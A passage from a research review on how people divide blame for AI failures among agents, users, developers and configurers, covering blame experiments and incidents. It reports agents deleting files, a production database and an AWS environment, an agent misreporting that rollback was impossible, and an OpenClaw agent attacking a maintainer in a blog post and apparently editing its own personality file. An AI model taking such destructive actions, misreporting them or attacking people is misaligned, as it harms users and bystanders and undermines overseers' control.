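| AI, no crash | −43 | +137 |
| Mechanical, crash | −17 | −14 |

Participants held the AI system partly responsible if it was on, but not the mechanical device, even though they described both as tools. It made no difference whether the AI spoke to the driver or made the steering wheel vibrate, although a voice is surely more human than a vibration. The word "AI" seems to have been enough for participants to assign the system some responsibility.

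The evidence about the driver is less clear. Longin and colleagues conclude that people hold drivers less responsible only when the device is an AI, because the 17-point fall with the mechanical device was not statistically significant. But the follow-up had half as many participants as the AI crash story, and 17 points is not very far from the 28-point fall with the AI. People may excuse a driver slightly for relying on any warning device.

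The AI also got far more credit than blame. Participants held it about as responsible as the driver when the driver avoided the crash, but rated it 68 points lower than the driver when the driver crashed. The driver's rating hardly depended on the outcome. Longin and colleagues point out that people also see human advisers as more in control of good outcomes than of bad ones. They compare their result with Stuart and Kneer's finding that observers blamed a robot less when people had fallen ill. The pattern in these results would not help a company that wanted to shift blame onto its AI.

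### Blame for other AI systems

Blaming one AI may also affect what people think of other AIs. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) used a story about an assistant who deliberately downloads malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind, which gets colleagues into trouble. In a neutral version, the assistant downloads ordinary software by the usual procedure. In the first experiment, 720 Americans read about either a chatbot or a human personal assistant, then rated from 1 to 7 how likely that assistant, and such assistants in general, were to behave immorally.

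The bad chatbot raised the rating for chatbot assistants in general from 2.74 to 3.93, and the bad human raised the rating for human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. The difference between these rises was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, 684 people read about an assistant called Ezal, either a human or an AI, and rated AIs and humans in general. A bad AI raised the rating for all AIs from 2.51 to 3.61, but a bad human left the rating for humans almost unchanged (4.05 and 4.15).

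Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. They suggest that people see AIs as much alike but know from experience how much humans vary. They cite an earlier series of 13 experiments on government welfare programmes, which also found that people generalised more from an algorithm's mistakes than from a human's. In their second experiment, the spillover occurred even though the AI had a personal name, but that experiment changed several things at once, so it did not test the effect of the name alone.

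The double standard was in how much opinions changed. Even after reading about the AI's sabotage, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to behave immorally than humans in general. The ratings also measure expected behaviour rather than blame, since other AIs had no part in the sabotage. Still, if people generalise this readily, one developer's misbehaving system may also damage the reputations of more careful competitors.

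### Apologies and confessions

In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of constitutional law lecture notes (*Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*). The professor, William Baude of the University of Chicago, later recovered the files from Dropbox. Claude wrote in its reply to him, "I deleted your files through my own carelessness", and Tom's Hardware called it a "humbled agent" in the headline.

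A confession like this could encourage the mind perception that Joo studied. Admitting carelessness implies that the agent could have taken care, and a humble tone implies that it feels something. The confession also blames only the agent, leaving out who gave it permission to delete files and whether anything in the set-up should have stopped it.

Designers have a reason to make systems accept fault. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), which compares rote, empathic and explanatory apologies from chatbots, cites earlier work in which robots that accepted responsibility for an error kept people's trust better than robots that blamed something else. One of the robots' lines was "There was a failure in my speech module". Many of the chatbot users, however, distinguished the code from the programmer and the company instead of treating "the system" as a single thing that could be at fault. The paper leaves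 to later research how people would react to an apology that blamed one of these. The robot results also don't show whether a machine's admission of fault lowers blame for its developer or configurer, because trust and blame are different judgements. Someone may go on using an agent while thinking that its maker did wrong.

An AI's confession is poor evidence of what went wrong, whatever its effect on blame. A language model produces text that fits the conversation so far, and an apology fits a conversation with an angry user whether or not the model did anything. In the AI Weirdness post *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, the blogger told ChatGPT that it had recommended hiring a giraffe as chief executive, and asked it to revisit that advice. That conversation had never taken place, but ChatGPT could still apologise for it.

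Claude's confession differs from this in one important way, because the files really were gone. An agent, or anyone else with access, can often reread the commands it ran, but those commands do not record a motive. When a user asks why it deleted a folder, the model writes a new answer, and it has no dependable way to look up the computation that led to the deletion. "Carelessness" is a plausible description, of the kind a bystander might give. It does not show whether the model misread the request or received a misleading file path or a badly written system prompt.

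*Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025), an article by Benj Edwards that Creative Collaboration and techbargains6 reposted, notes that a model may describe its own abilities slightly differently each time someone asks the same question. Its main example is a coding agent made by Replit that deleted a production database belonging to a user, Jason Lemkin. When Lemkin asked whether he could roll the database back to an earlier version, the agent replied that this was "impossible in this case" and that it had destroyed every version. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

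## When do people blame those who built or configured the system?

Participants blame a careless developer heavily when they read about one, but most stories in blame experiments don't mention anyone who built or set up the AI, and neither does an AI's confession. Carro and Lagnado added a careless developer to their bank-hacking story for a fourth experiment, in which about 160 new participants rated the user (Henry Brown), the AI and the developer on separate scales.

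The story had two versions, and the developer was at fault in both. In one, Brown ordered the hacking. The developer's tests had shown that the AI could identify banks' systems and suggest ways to attack them, but the developer released it anyway to stay ahead of competitors. In the other, Brown asked only for money, and the AI decided to hack. The developer had done too little security testing, and Brown left the AI unsupervised to go grocery shopping.

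| Party | Blame when Brown orders the hacking | Blame when Brown asks only for money |
|---|---|---|
| User (Brown) | 87.5 | 36.4 |
| AI system | 49.2 | 68.5 |
| Developer | 77.8 | 82.2 |

When Brown had asked only for money, participants blamed the developer more than the AI that robbed the bank. This counts against the idea that people readily use an AI as a scapegoat for its maker. But participants were told that the developer had been careless. After a real failure, someone has to find out whether the developer was careless, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

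Participants blamed the developer no more for releasing a system it knew to be dangerous than for failing to test it properly. They rated the developer's ability to foresee the losses at 81 when it knew of the danger and 62 when it had not tested enough, so they did notice the difference. Under the path model, the higher foreseeability should have increased blame. The most likely explanation is that the version in which the developer knew also includes a user who sets out to rob a bank, which makes the developer look less bad by comparison.

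### Does a careless developer help the user?

Carro and Lagnado compared these ratings with those from their second experiment, which had no developer. When Brown asked only for money, his blame fell from 50 without a developer to 36 with one. The AI's blame fell from 74 to 68, a difference that could be due to chance. They conclude that adding another human to the story changes how people judge the humans but not how they judge the AI.

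The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The fall in Brown's blame was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044), and a direct test did not show that it was larger than the fall in the AI's blame. The two experiments also used separately recruited groups, and the later group was about nine years older on average.

Participants in the second experiment also read that Brown wanted the money for a political campaign, a detail left out of the fourth. The first experiment may be a better comparison because it mentioned neither a campaign nor a developer. Brown's blame there was 45, and a fall from 45 to 36 could easily be chance with samples of this size. But in the fourth experiment, Brown also neglected to supervise the AI, which should have raised his blame and may have hidden part of the developer's effect.

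Adding the developer to the story more clearly changed participants' estimates of how likely the losses would have been without Brown. When he ordered the hacking, the average estimate was 24 out of 100 without the developer in the story and 59 with it. Presumably participants thought that once a company had released such a system, somebody else would have used it to rob a bank. Yet they blamed Brown, who had still ordered the robbery, just as much as before.

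In a fifth experiment, blame for Brown fell although the story contained no new person. Another 160 participants read that the AI consisted of a language model, which interpreted the request and planned the steps, and an "agentic tool", which had access to the necessary resources and carried out the steps. When Brown asked only for money, he got 28 points of blame, the language model 70 and the tool 79. The two components averaged about 75, almost the same as the undivided AI, but Brown's blame had dropped by more than 20 points. Even compared with the first experiment, it was about 17 points lower, a difference unlikely to be chance. When Brown ordered the hacking, dividing the AI did not reduce his blame, which was 93 points.

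Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility over all the parties a story names, even when the ratings need not add up to a fixed total. If so, the developer's mere presence in the fourth experiment may have reduced the responsibility people assigned to Brown, and the developer's negligence may have mattered little. Adding another party helps Brown only when Brown's request was innocent.

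Participants also blamed the component that carried out the robbery slightly more than the one that planned it. Something similar could happen with the lost furniture orders, where the laboratory made the model that chose the folder and the consultancy decided what the agent could delete. An incident report that described the model and its tools separately would probably help Dana and might direct attention to the permissions.

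### People who set the rules

None of Carro and Lagnado's stories includes someone who configures the AI, such as by writing a system prompt, choosing its permissions or fine-tuning it for a purpose. Few experiments isolate this role, and the closest ones concern cars and blog posts.

McManus and Rutchick, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Attribution of Moral Responsibility* (2019), asked people about a fatal crash involving either an ordinary car with a human driver or an autonomous vehicle programmed by its manufacturer or owner. An owner who programs the car, rather than just buying it, is a configurer. How responsible participants held the "driver" depended on these features of the technology.

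In 2024, McManus, Mesick and Rutchick extended this work to other parties and to robot soldiers in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*. They found that people blamed human drivers and soldiers more than those who had handed the job to a machine. The manufacturer and the technology company's executives received more blame when the human was less involved in the harm or did not know about the programming that led to it. The pattern held whether participants rated each party separately or divided a fixed total of blame, so the fixed total can't explain it, though it may explain the fall in the company's share in Joo's studies.

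These results suggest that people blame someone more for a machine's rules the more that person helped set them and knew what they were. A user like Dana, who had never seen the agent's system prompt, might therefore receive less blame. But the owner who programs a car also uses it, while the consultancy in the furniture case set rules for a system that other people would use. These experiments do not show how much people would blame that kind of configurer.

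Fine-tuning is another way to configure a system. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, told 1,802 people in four countries about Robin, who produces a blog post, skims it and publishes it. Depending on the version, Robin writes the post by hand, uses a standard language model, or uses a model fine-tuned on Robin's earlier writing, and the post is full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much credit or blame Robin deserved. The table shows how the ratings changed when Robin used the fine-tuned model instead of the standard one.

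| Country | Change in credit for a useful post | Change in blame for a harmful post |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +14.3 | +1.8 |
| United States | +17.6 | −2.7 |
| Singapore | +17.6 | +3.7 |
| China | +5.1 | +5.3 |

Personalising the model significantly increased the credit Robin received everywhere except China. It had no reliable effect on blame outside China. In China, blame rose, but the increase was barely significant (p = 0.045) and was no longer significant once Earp and colleagues controlled for participants' experience with language models and attitudes to technology.

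The researchers had predicted this asymmetry between credit and blame. A person has to contribute effort or skill to earn credit, and Robin's earlier writing counts as a contribution. But carelessness is enough to earn blame, and Robin was equally careless in every version. One American participant wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility."

Earp and colleagues varied whether Robin had configured the model, but not whether Robin had done it badly, so their study doesn't show that people are indifferent to how someone configures an AI. Nothing in the story connects the disinformation to the fine-tuning. If Robin had trained the model on old posts full of conspiracy theories, participants might well have blamed Robin for that as well as for failing to check the result.

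British participants also blamed Robin 11 to 13 points more for using either kind of model than for writing the post by hand. Americans and Chinese participants did not reliably do so. (Earp and colleagues discarded the comparison for Singapore because of a programming error.) In the driving story of Longin and colleagues, by contrast, people held the driver less responsible when an AI warning system was switched on. Robin had time to read the post properly, whereas the driver was at a junction in bad visibility, so some British participants may have seen the model as a shortcut.

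Interviews give a rougher idea of what people look for when they haven't been told who configured a system. Among the 28 people Jaime Banks interviewed for *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, those who knew more about AI often faulted the user's prompting. One complained that the user "did not give clear parameters". Prompting, like configuring, means giving a system instructions, though the two are not quite the same. People who write good prompts may more easily see what a bad one lacks.

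In one of Banks's invented scenes, an AI decides that a worker is not productive enough and blocks everything on the worker's computer that isn't work. Most of the 28 participants thought this was bad, but seven were undecided, mostly because they did not know whether the worker or a manager had asked for it. In effect, they wanted to know who had configured the AI before they judged it. Banks asked about bad behaviour in general and did not measure how much blame a manager would get.

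A better experiment would keep Dana's request and the deletion the same and vary only what the consultancy did. In different versions, the consultancy might have left the confirmation step on, removed it to save people trouble, or removed it after a warning from the laboratory. Until someone runs such an experiment, real disputes are the best guide to how people argue about configurers, although the people involved often have a stake in the outcome.

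### Kiro and the AWS outage

In December 2025 a service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, went down for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system. According to Engadget's summary of that report, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Kiro decided it needed to "delete and recreate the environment".

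Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the incident briefly interrupted Cost Explorer, which customers use to track spending, in one of its 39 regions. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro by default requests authorisation before it acts, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Gizmodo adds that two people normally have to approve Kiro's changes.

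The newspaper's sources stressed how freely the agent had acted. According to The Decoder, a senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention. The employee was including a second outage, which involved Q Developer, another Amazon tool. Amazon says the claim of a second event affecting AWS is "entirely false".

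The two accounts of the December outage are compatible, because Kiro chose to delete the environment and its permissions allowed it to. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. An engineer with too much access could indeed have deleted the environment, but might have chosen a less drastic repair. Whether Kiro chose badly depends on what the engineer using it asked for and what other repairs were available, and Amazon's statement doesn't cover either.

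"User error" is also an odd name for this mistake. The user was the engineer who ran Kiro, but setting access controls is a configurer's job, and Amazon does not say whether the engineer or somebody else set them. If somebody else did, calling it user error blames the engineer for a decision made higher up, and the engineer starts to look like a moral crumple zone.

Amazon could not have shifted the blame outside the company, because it built, configured and deployed Kiro and employed the person using it. The statement protects the product, which Amazon also sells by subscription. The newsletter Last Week in AWS accused Amazon of sacrificing its engineers' reputations to avoid admitting that its AI tool might have played a part. That is a guess about motive, though a reasonable one. Managers share some responsibility whether or not the tool played a part, since Engadget reports that they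 had set a target for 80% of developers to use Kiro every week and were tracking it closely.

After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The new rule shows that Amazon could have required this extra check earlier, but it doesn't prove that Amazon was at fault. Amazon says it improves its safeguards after any incident.

A similar argument followed in March 2026, when Amazon's retail website had several outages. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that, according to CNBC, the reference was gone before the meeting to discuss the incidents. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that the cause of that incident was unrelated to AI, and that the company's systems had let a "user error" do more damage than it should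 have.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent took from an old internal wiki. Perhaps the engineer should have checked the advice, but somebody also decided which documents the agent could read and left an outdated one among them. Calling this "user error" also hides that decision.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

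In another case, from February 2026, the configurer was one anonymous person rather than someone inside a large company, as at Amazon. An AI agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular free library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain it, rejected the contribution because the project reserved such easy tasks for human newcomers. The agent then researched Shambaugh's past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity.

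The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run an agent on their own computer with the language model of their choice. A text file named SOUL.md sets the agent's personality. Shambaugh published the file in his fourth post about the affair, along with an account from the operator, who had come forward anonymously.

The operator described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They said they had not told the agent to attack Shambaugh and had not read the post before it went up. They had mostly left the agent alone and sent it very short replies when it reported a problem.

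This denial is less comforting given the agent's personality file, which described it as a god of scientific programming and contained instructions to hold strong opinions, stand its ground when it was right, and not let humans or other AIs intimidate it. The file also had rules against being obnoxious and leaking private information, but it allowed almost everything else. It doesn't mention Shambaugh or suggest publishing attacks on people, but an agent with these instructions is more likely to treat a rejected contribution as a fight.

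So the operator may have been telling the truth and still deserve blame. Denying that the attack was intentional doesn't settle whether the operator could and should have prevented an accident. By giving a machine a combative personality, a blog and almost no supervision, the operator had given up the chance to stop the post.

OpenClaw agents can edit their own personality files, and the operator believed that the agent had added or changed some of the lines, including the one about standing its ground. If so, the agent partly configured itself, and the operator intended less of what happened. But the operator could still have prevented almost as much, since they could have read the file from time to time or stopped the agent from changing it.

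The developers of the underlying models also bear some blame. Shambaugh pointed out that the file was fairly tame and contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards. A model that makes a personal attack because of a few lines of bravado has a fault that its developer might have found in testing. But the operator had switched among models from several companies, so it is hard to tell which developer's model was at fault.

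The same questions can be put to the configurer in both disputes.

| Question about the configurer | Kiro outage | matplotlib attack |
|---|---|---|
| Who was it? | Whoever at Amazon set the engineer's permissions and the approval rules | The anonymous operator |
| What did they control? | What Kiro could change, and who had to approve it | The first version of the personality file, the agent's accounts, the choice of models and how closely to watch it |
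| What did they foresee? | Amazon says the permissions were broader than expected; a senior employee called the outages foreseeable | Apparently not an attack, though quarrels with maintainers were easy to predict |
| What could they have prevented? | The deletion, by narrowing the permissions or insisting on a second approval | The post, by reading it before publication; some of the harm, by taking it down and stopping the agent sooner |

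Both configurers appear blameworthy for an accident, and a single approval step would probably have prevented the harm in each case. The operator's supervision looks worse, but Amazon had more expertise and had already designed the approval step that failed to apply. Unlike most of the victims in this report's earlier cases, Shambaugh did nothing that led to the harm except decline a contribution, which was his job.

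### What developers ask of configurers

AI companies have published their own views on who is responsible for what, mainly in documents they use to train their models. Anthropic calls whoever configures the system an "operator", while OpenAI calls them a "developer", meaning a business or programmer who builds something with OpenAI's model.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, states that operators must accept the company's usage policies and thereby take on responsibility for appropriate use of Claude on their platforms. Claude should treat an operator's instructions roughly as an employee treats those of a fairly trusted employer. It should follow an unusual instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for it, but be more cautious the more harm the instruction could do. Operators can restrict what Claude does for users, but they may not use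 Claude against them. Claude should trust users somewhat less than operators by default. If a user lies about the circumstances to get help, Anthropic considers that at least part of the responsibility for any harm shifts to the user.

The constitution also holds Claude to a higher standard for actions it takes without instructions than for actions it is told to take. Anthropic compares this to a financial adviser, who is more culpable for moving a client's money into bad investments unasked than for doing so at the client's request. Carro and Lagnado's participants judged the hacking AI similarly, blaming it far more when it chose the crime than when Brown ordered it.

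OpenAI's Model Spec, as of the end of 2025, deals mainly with whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's rules come first, then the configurer's instructions, then the user's. It adds that agents should stay within the scope of action they have agreed with the people they work for and avoid unwanted side effects, particularly ones that are hard to reverse.

These documents assign duties, but they don't settle blame, let alone liability. They are also written by developers, who benefit if the public accepts that configurers are responsible for what happens on their own platforms. Even so, both companies leave a good deal to the model, and therefore to themselves, because they train it. An agent that followed either document well would have asked Dana before deleting the orders, even though the consultancy had removed the step that forced it to ask.

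The duties are also hard for outsiders to apply. Dana could not see the agent's system prompt or permissions, so she would not be able to tell whether the model had ignored an instruction to ask first or had never received one, and therefore whether to blame the laboratory or the consultancy. Shambaugh learned what was in the personality file only because the operator chose to come forward.

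## Do people blame themselves when they worked with the AI?

So far, other people have judged Dana, the bookkeeper whose request led to the loss of the wholesaler's orders, but she also has to judge herself. She typed the request, and the agent chose the folder. Psychologists make opposite predictions about how she will divide the blame between herself and the agent.

People with a self-serving bias would be expected to blame the agent for a failure rather than themselves. *Users taking the blame?*, a paper on service robots, reviews earlier experiments in which people showed this bias towards technology as well as towards other people. The paper suggests that machines are easy to blame because users think a machine treats everyone alike and so cannot meet their particular needs.

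The other prediction is that Dana will take more of the blame than she would have if a human technician had deleted the folder. She will do so if she sees the AI as a tool that can only follow its instructions and programming, because then only she could have acted differently. Carro and Lagnado's participants seem to have reasoned this way about the AI that hacked a bank under orders.

### Evidence that people blame the machine

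Li, Cui and Hsieh, in *Whose Responsibility, Humans or Automation?* (2024), expect users to show self-serving bias towards automation, but note that few researchers have studied actual users doing real tasks. One exception is *Do We Blame it on the Machine?* (2022), in which Jia, Wu and Sundar sent 31 college students on a treasure hunt with a smartphone app that helped them navigate, and encouraged them to think of the app as an intelligent teammate. Afterwards, the researchers told each student that they had come either 1st or 68th out of 74, regardless of their performance.

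Winners and losers did not differ significantly in how they rated the app or themselves, though the difference in self-ratings was nearly significant (p = 0.06) and in the self-serving direction. Among less sociable students, winners took more credit than losers, as self-serving bias predicts. But losers in this group also tended to see less intention in the app than winners did, which is the opposite of blaming it. Among more sociable students, winning or losing mattered less or had the reverse effect.

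Thirty-one people are too few to establish a pattern this complicated. The students also rated whether they felt in control of the game and whether the app acted deliberately. Neither rating measures blame. For example, someone who has just come 68th may reasonably conclude that they were not in control.

In *Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?* (Gonzalez, Amo and Smith, 2026), 48 people divided responsibility between a human analyst and an AI system. Those who believed more strongly that automation is perfect blamed the analyst less and the AI more, though they might have been expected to suspect the human. If the AI had seemed perfect, the analyst had little reason to check its work. In the path model's terms, this belief weakens the analyst's obligation to prevent the error.

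In Gonzalez and colleagues' study, participants who considered themselves experts on AI also blamed the AI more after it failed, whereas the knowledgeable people in Banks's interviews often blamed the user. Gonzalez and colleagues measured participants' beliefs rather than varying them, so something else about the participants may explain the results. The participants were also judging an analyst in a story, not a failure of their own.

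*Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023) provides better evidence from three experiments with 1,259 people. The researchers registered their predictions in advance. In the first experiment, 391 Americans read about a Tesla whose owner had chosen its driving style. Some imagined owning the car, and others read about an owner called Alex. Everyone read one story in which the owner chose "Assertive" and the car hit a pedestrian, and another in which the owner chose "Chill" and the car stopped in time. They rated the owner from −50 (very bad, or a lot of blame) to 50 (very good, or a lot of praise).

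After the accident, participants gave themselves −32.6 on average and gave Alex −36.0. This small difference is less reliable than the statistical test suggests, because the test treats each person's several answers as if they came from different people. If each person were counted once, the difference would probably not be significant.

The result for the car is more reliable. Participants who imagined owning it rated its agency at 3.9 out of 7, while those who read about Alex rated it at 3.5. The car was the same in both versions, so people seem to have attributed more of a mind to it when they needed an excuse themselves.

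Dong and Bocian use agency as a stand-in for responsibility, which is debatable because people who saw more agency in a robot held it less responsible in the money game run by Kawai and colleagues. But Dong and Bocian also varied the AI's responsibility directly in a second experiment, and people were still lenient towards themselves. In a third experiment, people were lenient towards members of their own group. The bias did not reliably appear when the outcome was good.

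### Evidence that people blame themselves

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues provide the main evidence for the opposite prediction in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*. They ran four studies with 1,801 English speakers. In each, a human in a bank's loan department assesses applications with either an AI system or a colleague. An investigation then finds that the team made an error, but not which member made it. Some participants imagined being the human, and others read about a human called "Employee 1" or "Jo".

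Participants divided responsibility by moving a slider between the two team members. The table shows the average share, out of 100, that they gave to the human employee, whose teammate was either an AI or a colleague.

| Study and error | Whose share | Teammate is an AI | Teammate is a person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discriminatory lending | Participant's own | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
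| 2: falsified client information | Employee 1's | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| 2: wrong file numbers | Employee 1's | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3: loans that clients couldn't afford | Participant's own | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4: discriminatory lending | Jo's | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| 4: discriminatory lending | Participant's own | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

(The paper's own summary gives 65.6 for the falsified information, and so a difference of about 14 points, but 64.6 agrees with its other statistics.)

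In every comparison, participants took a larger share of the responsibility when their teammate was an AI than when it was a human colleague. Whether the team had falsified a client's finances or put the wrong numbers on some files made little difference. Participants who imagined working with a colleague always gave the colleague more than half of the responsibility, as self-serving bias predicts. Those with an AI teammate took more than half themselves in two of the three studies.

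In the first study, the slider that participants saw had "You" at one end and the AI or the colleague at the other, so 50 was an equal split. The score of 47.8 means that participants gave the AI slightly more than half of the responsibility, though they still blamed themselves more than they would have with a colleague. The method section describes the slider differently, as running from "I am not responsible" to "I am responsible", which would make 47.8 a rating of how responsible participants felt.

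This kind of slider also can't show whether people feel guiltier. Suppose someone would rate their own responsibility at 40 out of 100 with either teammate, but would rate a colleague's at 48 and an AI's at 32. Their share of the total would rise from 45% with the colleague to 56% with the AI, about as much as in the fourth study, even though they felt no more responsible. So the result may only mean that people think an AI is a less suitable target for blame than a colleague. In the last three studies, participants also used a slider to choose who should take most of the punishment, and people have few ways to punish a loan-processing system.

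An experiment with separate ratings suggests that the slider alone doesn't explain the effect when people judge others. In Magni and Tang's *The Bot Made Me Do It* (2026), 341 business students in Singapore received a spreadsheet from a colleague called Alex, who had got help with the calculations from either ChatGPT or a friend. They rated Alex's responsibility at 5.20 out of 7 if the help came from ChatGPT and 4.87 if it came from a friend. The difference is modest, and the ratings include those from students whose spreadsheet had no mistakes. The experiment also doesn't show whether Alex would have felt more responsible after using ChatGPT.

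People in the bank studies disagreed more about who was responsible when the employee worked with an AI than with a colleague, which the averages don't show. In the first study, the standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary) was 33 with an AI and 24 with a colleague. In the second, it was about 23 with an AI and 11 to 15 with a colleague. When the teammate was a colleague, nothing in the story distinguished the two employees, so most people presumably left the slider near the middle. With an AI, some people gave most of the responsibility to the human and others gave most of it to the machine.

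### Freedom to decide

Nyilasy and colleagues think people assign more responsibility to the human because they see the AI as less autonomous. In the second study, participants also used sliders to compare how much freedom and independence each team member had. They gave the human about 70 out of 100 when the teammate was an AI and 53 when it was another employee. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable, autonomy accounted for 5.3 points of the overall 12.2-point effect, leaving more than half unexplained.

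How much of a mind people saw in the teammate did not explain the effect. In the fourth study, participants rated the AI lower than a colleague on abilities such as making plans and telling right from wrong, but these ratings did not predict how they divided responsibility. So even if an AI seemed clever, the people working with it might not blame themselves much less, as long as they thought its role left it little choice. Nyilasy and colleagues also tested whether people take the blame because an AI teammate threatens their sense of worth. The AI did not threaten them noticeably more than a colleague did, and people who felt more threatened took less responsibility.

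The autonomy explanation is plausible, but participants rated autonomy after they had divided the responsibility. Some may have decided that the human was to blame and then rated the human as more autonomous to fit that judgment, as Alicke's model would predict. A better test would vary the AI's freedom, for example by letting it approve loans alone in one version of the story and requiring the employee to sign off on each loan in another.

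Nyilasy and colleagues find it remarkable that participants blamed themselves at all, since they "had not done anything wrong". This seems too generous to the participants, because the story made them jointly responsible for checking applications and the team's decisions were discriminatory. A loan officer who failed to notice this would be partly to blame even if the AI had produced every bad decision. Participants who took more than half of the responsibility may have been thinking of this duty to check, which would matter more if they believed that the AI could not recognise discrimination.

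The participants also only imagined the job. Awad and Levine's defence of invented events applies to judgements of strangers, so it doesn't cover the results about self-blame. Accepting blame in a survey has no consequences, whereas a real loan officer who accepted it might lose her job. In the first study, Nyilasy and colleagues found that people who like to present themselves favourably didn't answer differently from others. None of the studies was preregistered, and all of them concern the same loan department.

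Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso (2025), in *Responsibility Attribution in Human Interactions with Everyday AI Systems*, seem to contradict them. Their 321 participants judged everyday decisions that a human and an AI had made together. Some judged as the person involved and others as an observer, and the outcome was either good or bad. Overall, participants tended to hold the AI more responsible than the human.

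Brailsford and colleagues compared the AI with the human beside it, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues compared a human who had an AI teammate with one who had a human teammate, so the two results are compatible. Both patterns appeared together in the first bank study. But observers in the bank studies gave the human about 65% of the blame, which conflicts with Brailsford and colleagues' overall finding. This may be because people expect a bank employee to supervise the software more closely than someone using an AI at home would.

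### Handing over a decision

All of these people judged a failure after it had happened, but someone who expects to feel bad about a decision could also give it to an AI beforehand. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) tested this with a real donation. By default, $5 would pay for a mosquito net for one child, but participants could switch to a $7 donation that would provide vitamin A for seven children. Some could instead delegate the choice to an AI, and others could delegate it to another participant. Those who delegated would never learn the outcome. The researchers paid out one donation in ten.

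In the larger of the two studies, with nearly 5,000 Germans and Americans, 27.8% of participants delegated their decision when they could give it to an AI, and 18.3% did when they could give it to a person. Those who delegated felt less responsible than those who decided for themselves, and the difference was greater when the delegate was an AI. Hüholt and Szech acknowledge that it is unclear whether delegating made people feel less responsible or people who already felt less responsible were more likely to delegate.

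In the smaller study, with 800 participants, far more people delegated to the AI than to a person, and their reasons suggest that guilt does not explain the difference. Of those who delegated to a person, 44% said they wanted to hand over responsibility, compared with 19% of those who delegated to the AI. These percentages represent about 12 and 13 people respectively, out of roughly 400 in each group. The additional people who delegated to the AI mostly gave other reasons, most commonly that it would make a better decision.

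Hüholt and Szech suspect that this belief is partly an excuse. Participants who could delegate to an AI rated AI's ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate to a person rated AI at 2.47 in both cases. Participants were assigned at random to a real or hypothetical donation, so their earlier opinions of AI don't explain the difference. People do seem to think better of an AI when they need it to make a hard choice for them, but the effect is small, and many of those who delegated may simply have thought the AI would choose well.

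Delegating could also reduce blame from other people. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) found evidence in a laboratory experiment that decision-makers can shed guilt more easily by delegating to machines than to people. Hüholt and Szech describe the result as lighter punishment when a delegated task turns out badly. This conflicts with the students' harsher view of Alex, who had used ChatGPT. Perhaps people expect someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet to check it, but don't expect the same checking from someone who has handed over the whole decision.

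Escaping other people's blame does not seem to be the main reason people delegate decisions to AI, though. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024) reports an experiment with economic games in which participants could let ChatGPT decide for them. They did so 42% of the time when the game hid this from others and 38% when it did not. Others could blame ChatGPT only if they knew it had made the decision, so the slight preference for secrecy suggests that participants had other motives, such as avoiding the written justification they would otherwise have had to give.

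### Keeping the money

In the donation study, participants had no money of their own at stake. *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (Tontrup and Sprigman, 2025) used a dictator game, in which one person divides a sum with another who has no say. Each participant had $10 to divide and could involve ChatGPT, although this made the experiment much longer. ChatGPT transferred the money by giving the recipient a payment code. In a control version, an ordinary computer program made the transfer instead.

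About 35% of participants involved ChatGPT, and they gave away significantly less money than those who did not. People with a more generous disposition were more likely to involve it, so the difference does not appear to come from less generous people choosing ChatGPT. Tontrup and Sprigman argue that more generous people would feel worse about keeping the money and so had more to gain from sharing the responsibility. Participants who held the AI more responsible for the transfer were also more likely to involve it.

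This is probably the most direct evidence that people use an AI to quiet their consciences, though Tontrup and Sprigman only infer the relief from what people did with the money. Another experiment gives evidence against the idea. According to RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm*, people who delegated to an AI in a dictator game made more generous choices than people who played for themselves. But in three other games, delegating made people less cooperative. Participants tended to delegate again if it had earned them more money, which suggests they were seeking profit more than escaping guilt.

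### Vague instructions

People can also avoid responsibility by not stating the objectionable part of a task. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid Americans to report ten die rolls, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6, so participants could earn more by lying. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or used one of three methods to instruct a simple program to report them. The second study, with 801 people, differed only in making the program optional. The two studies had very similar results.

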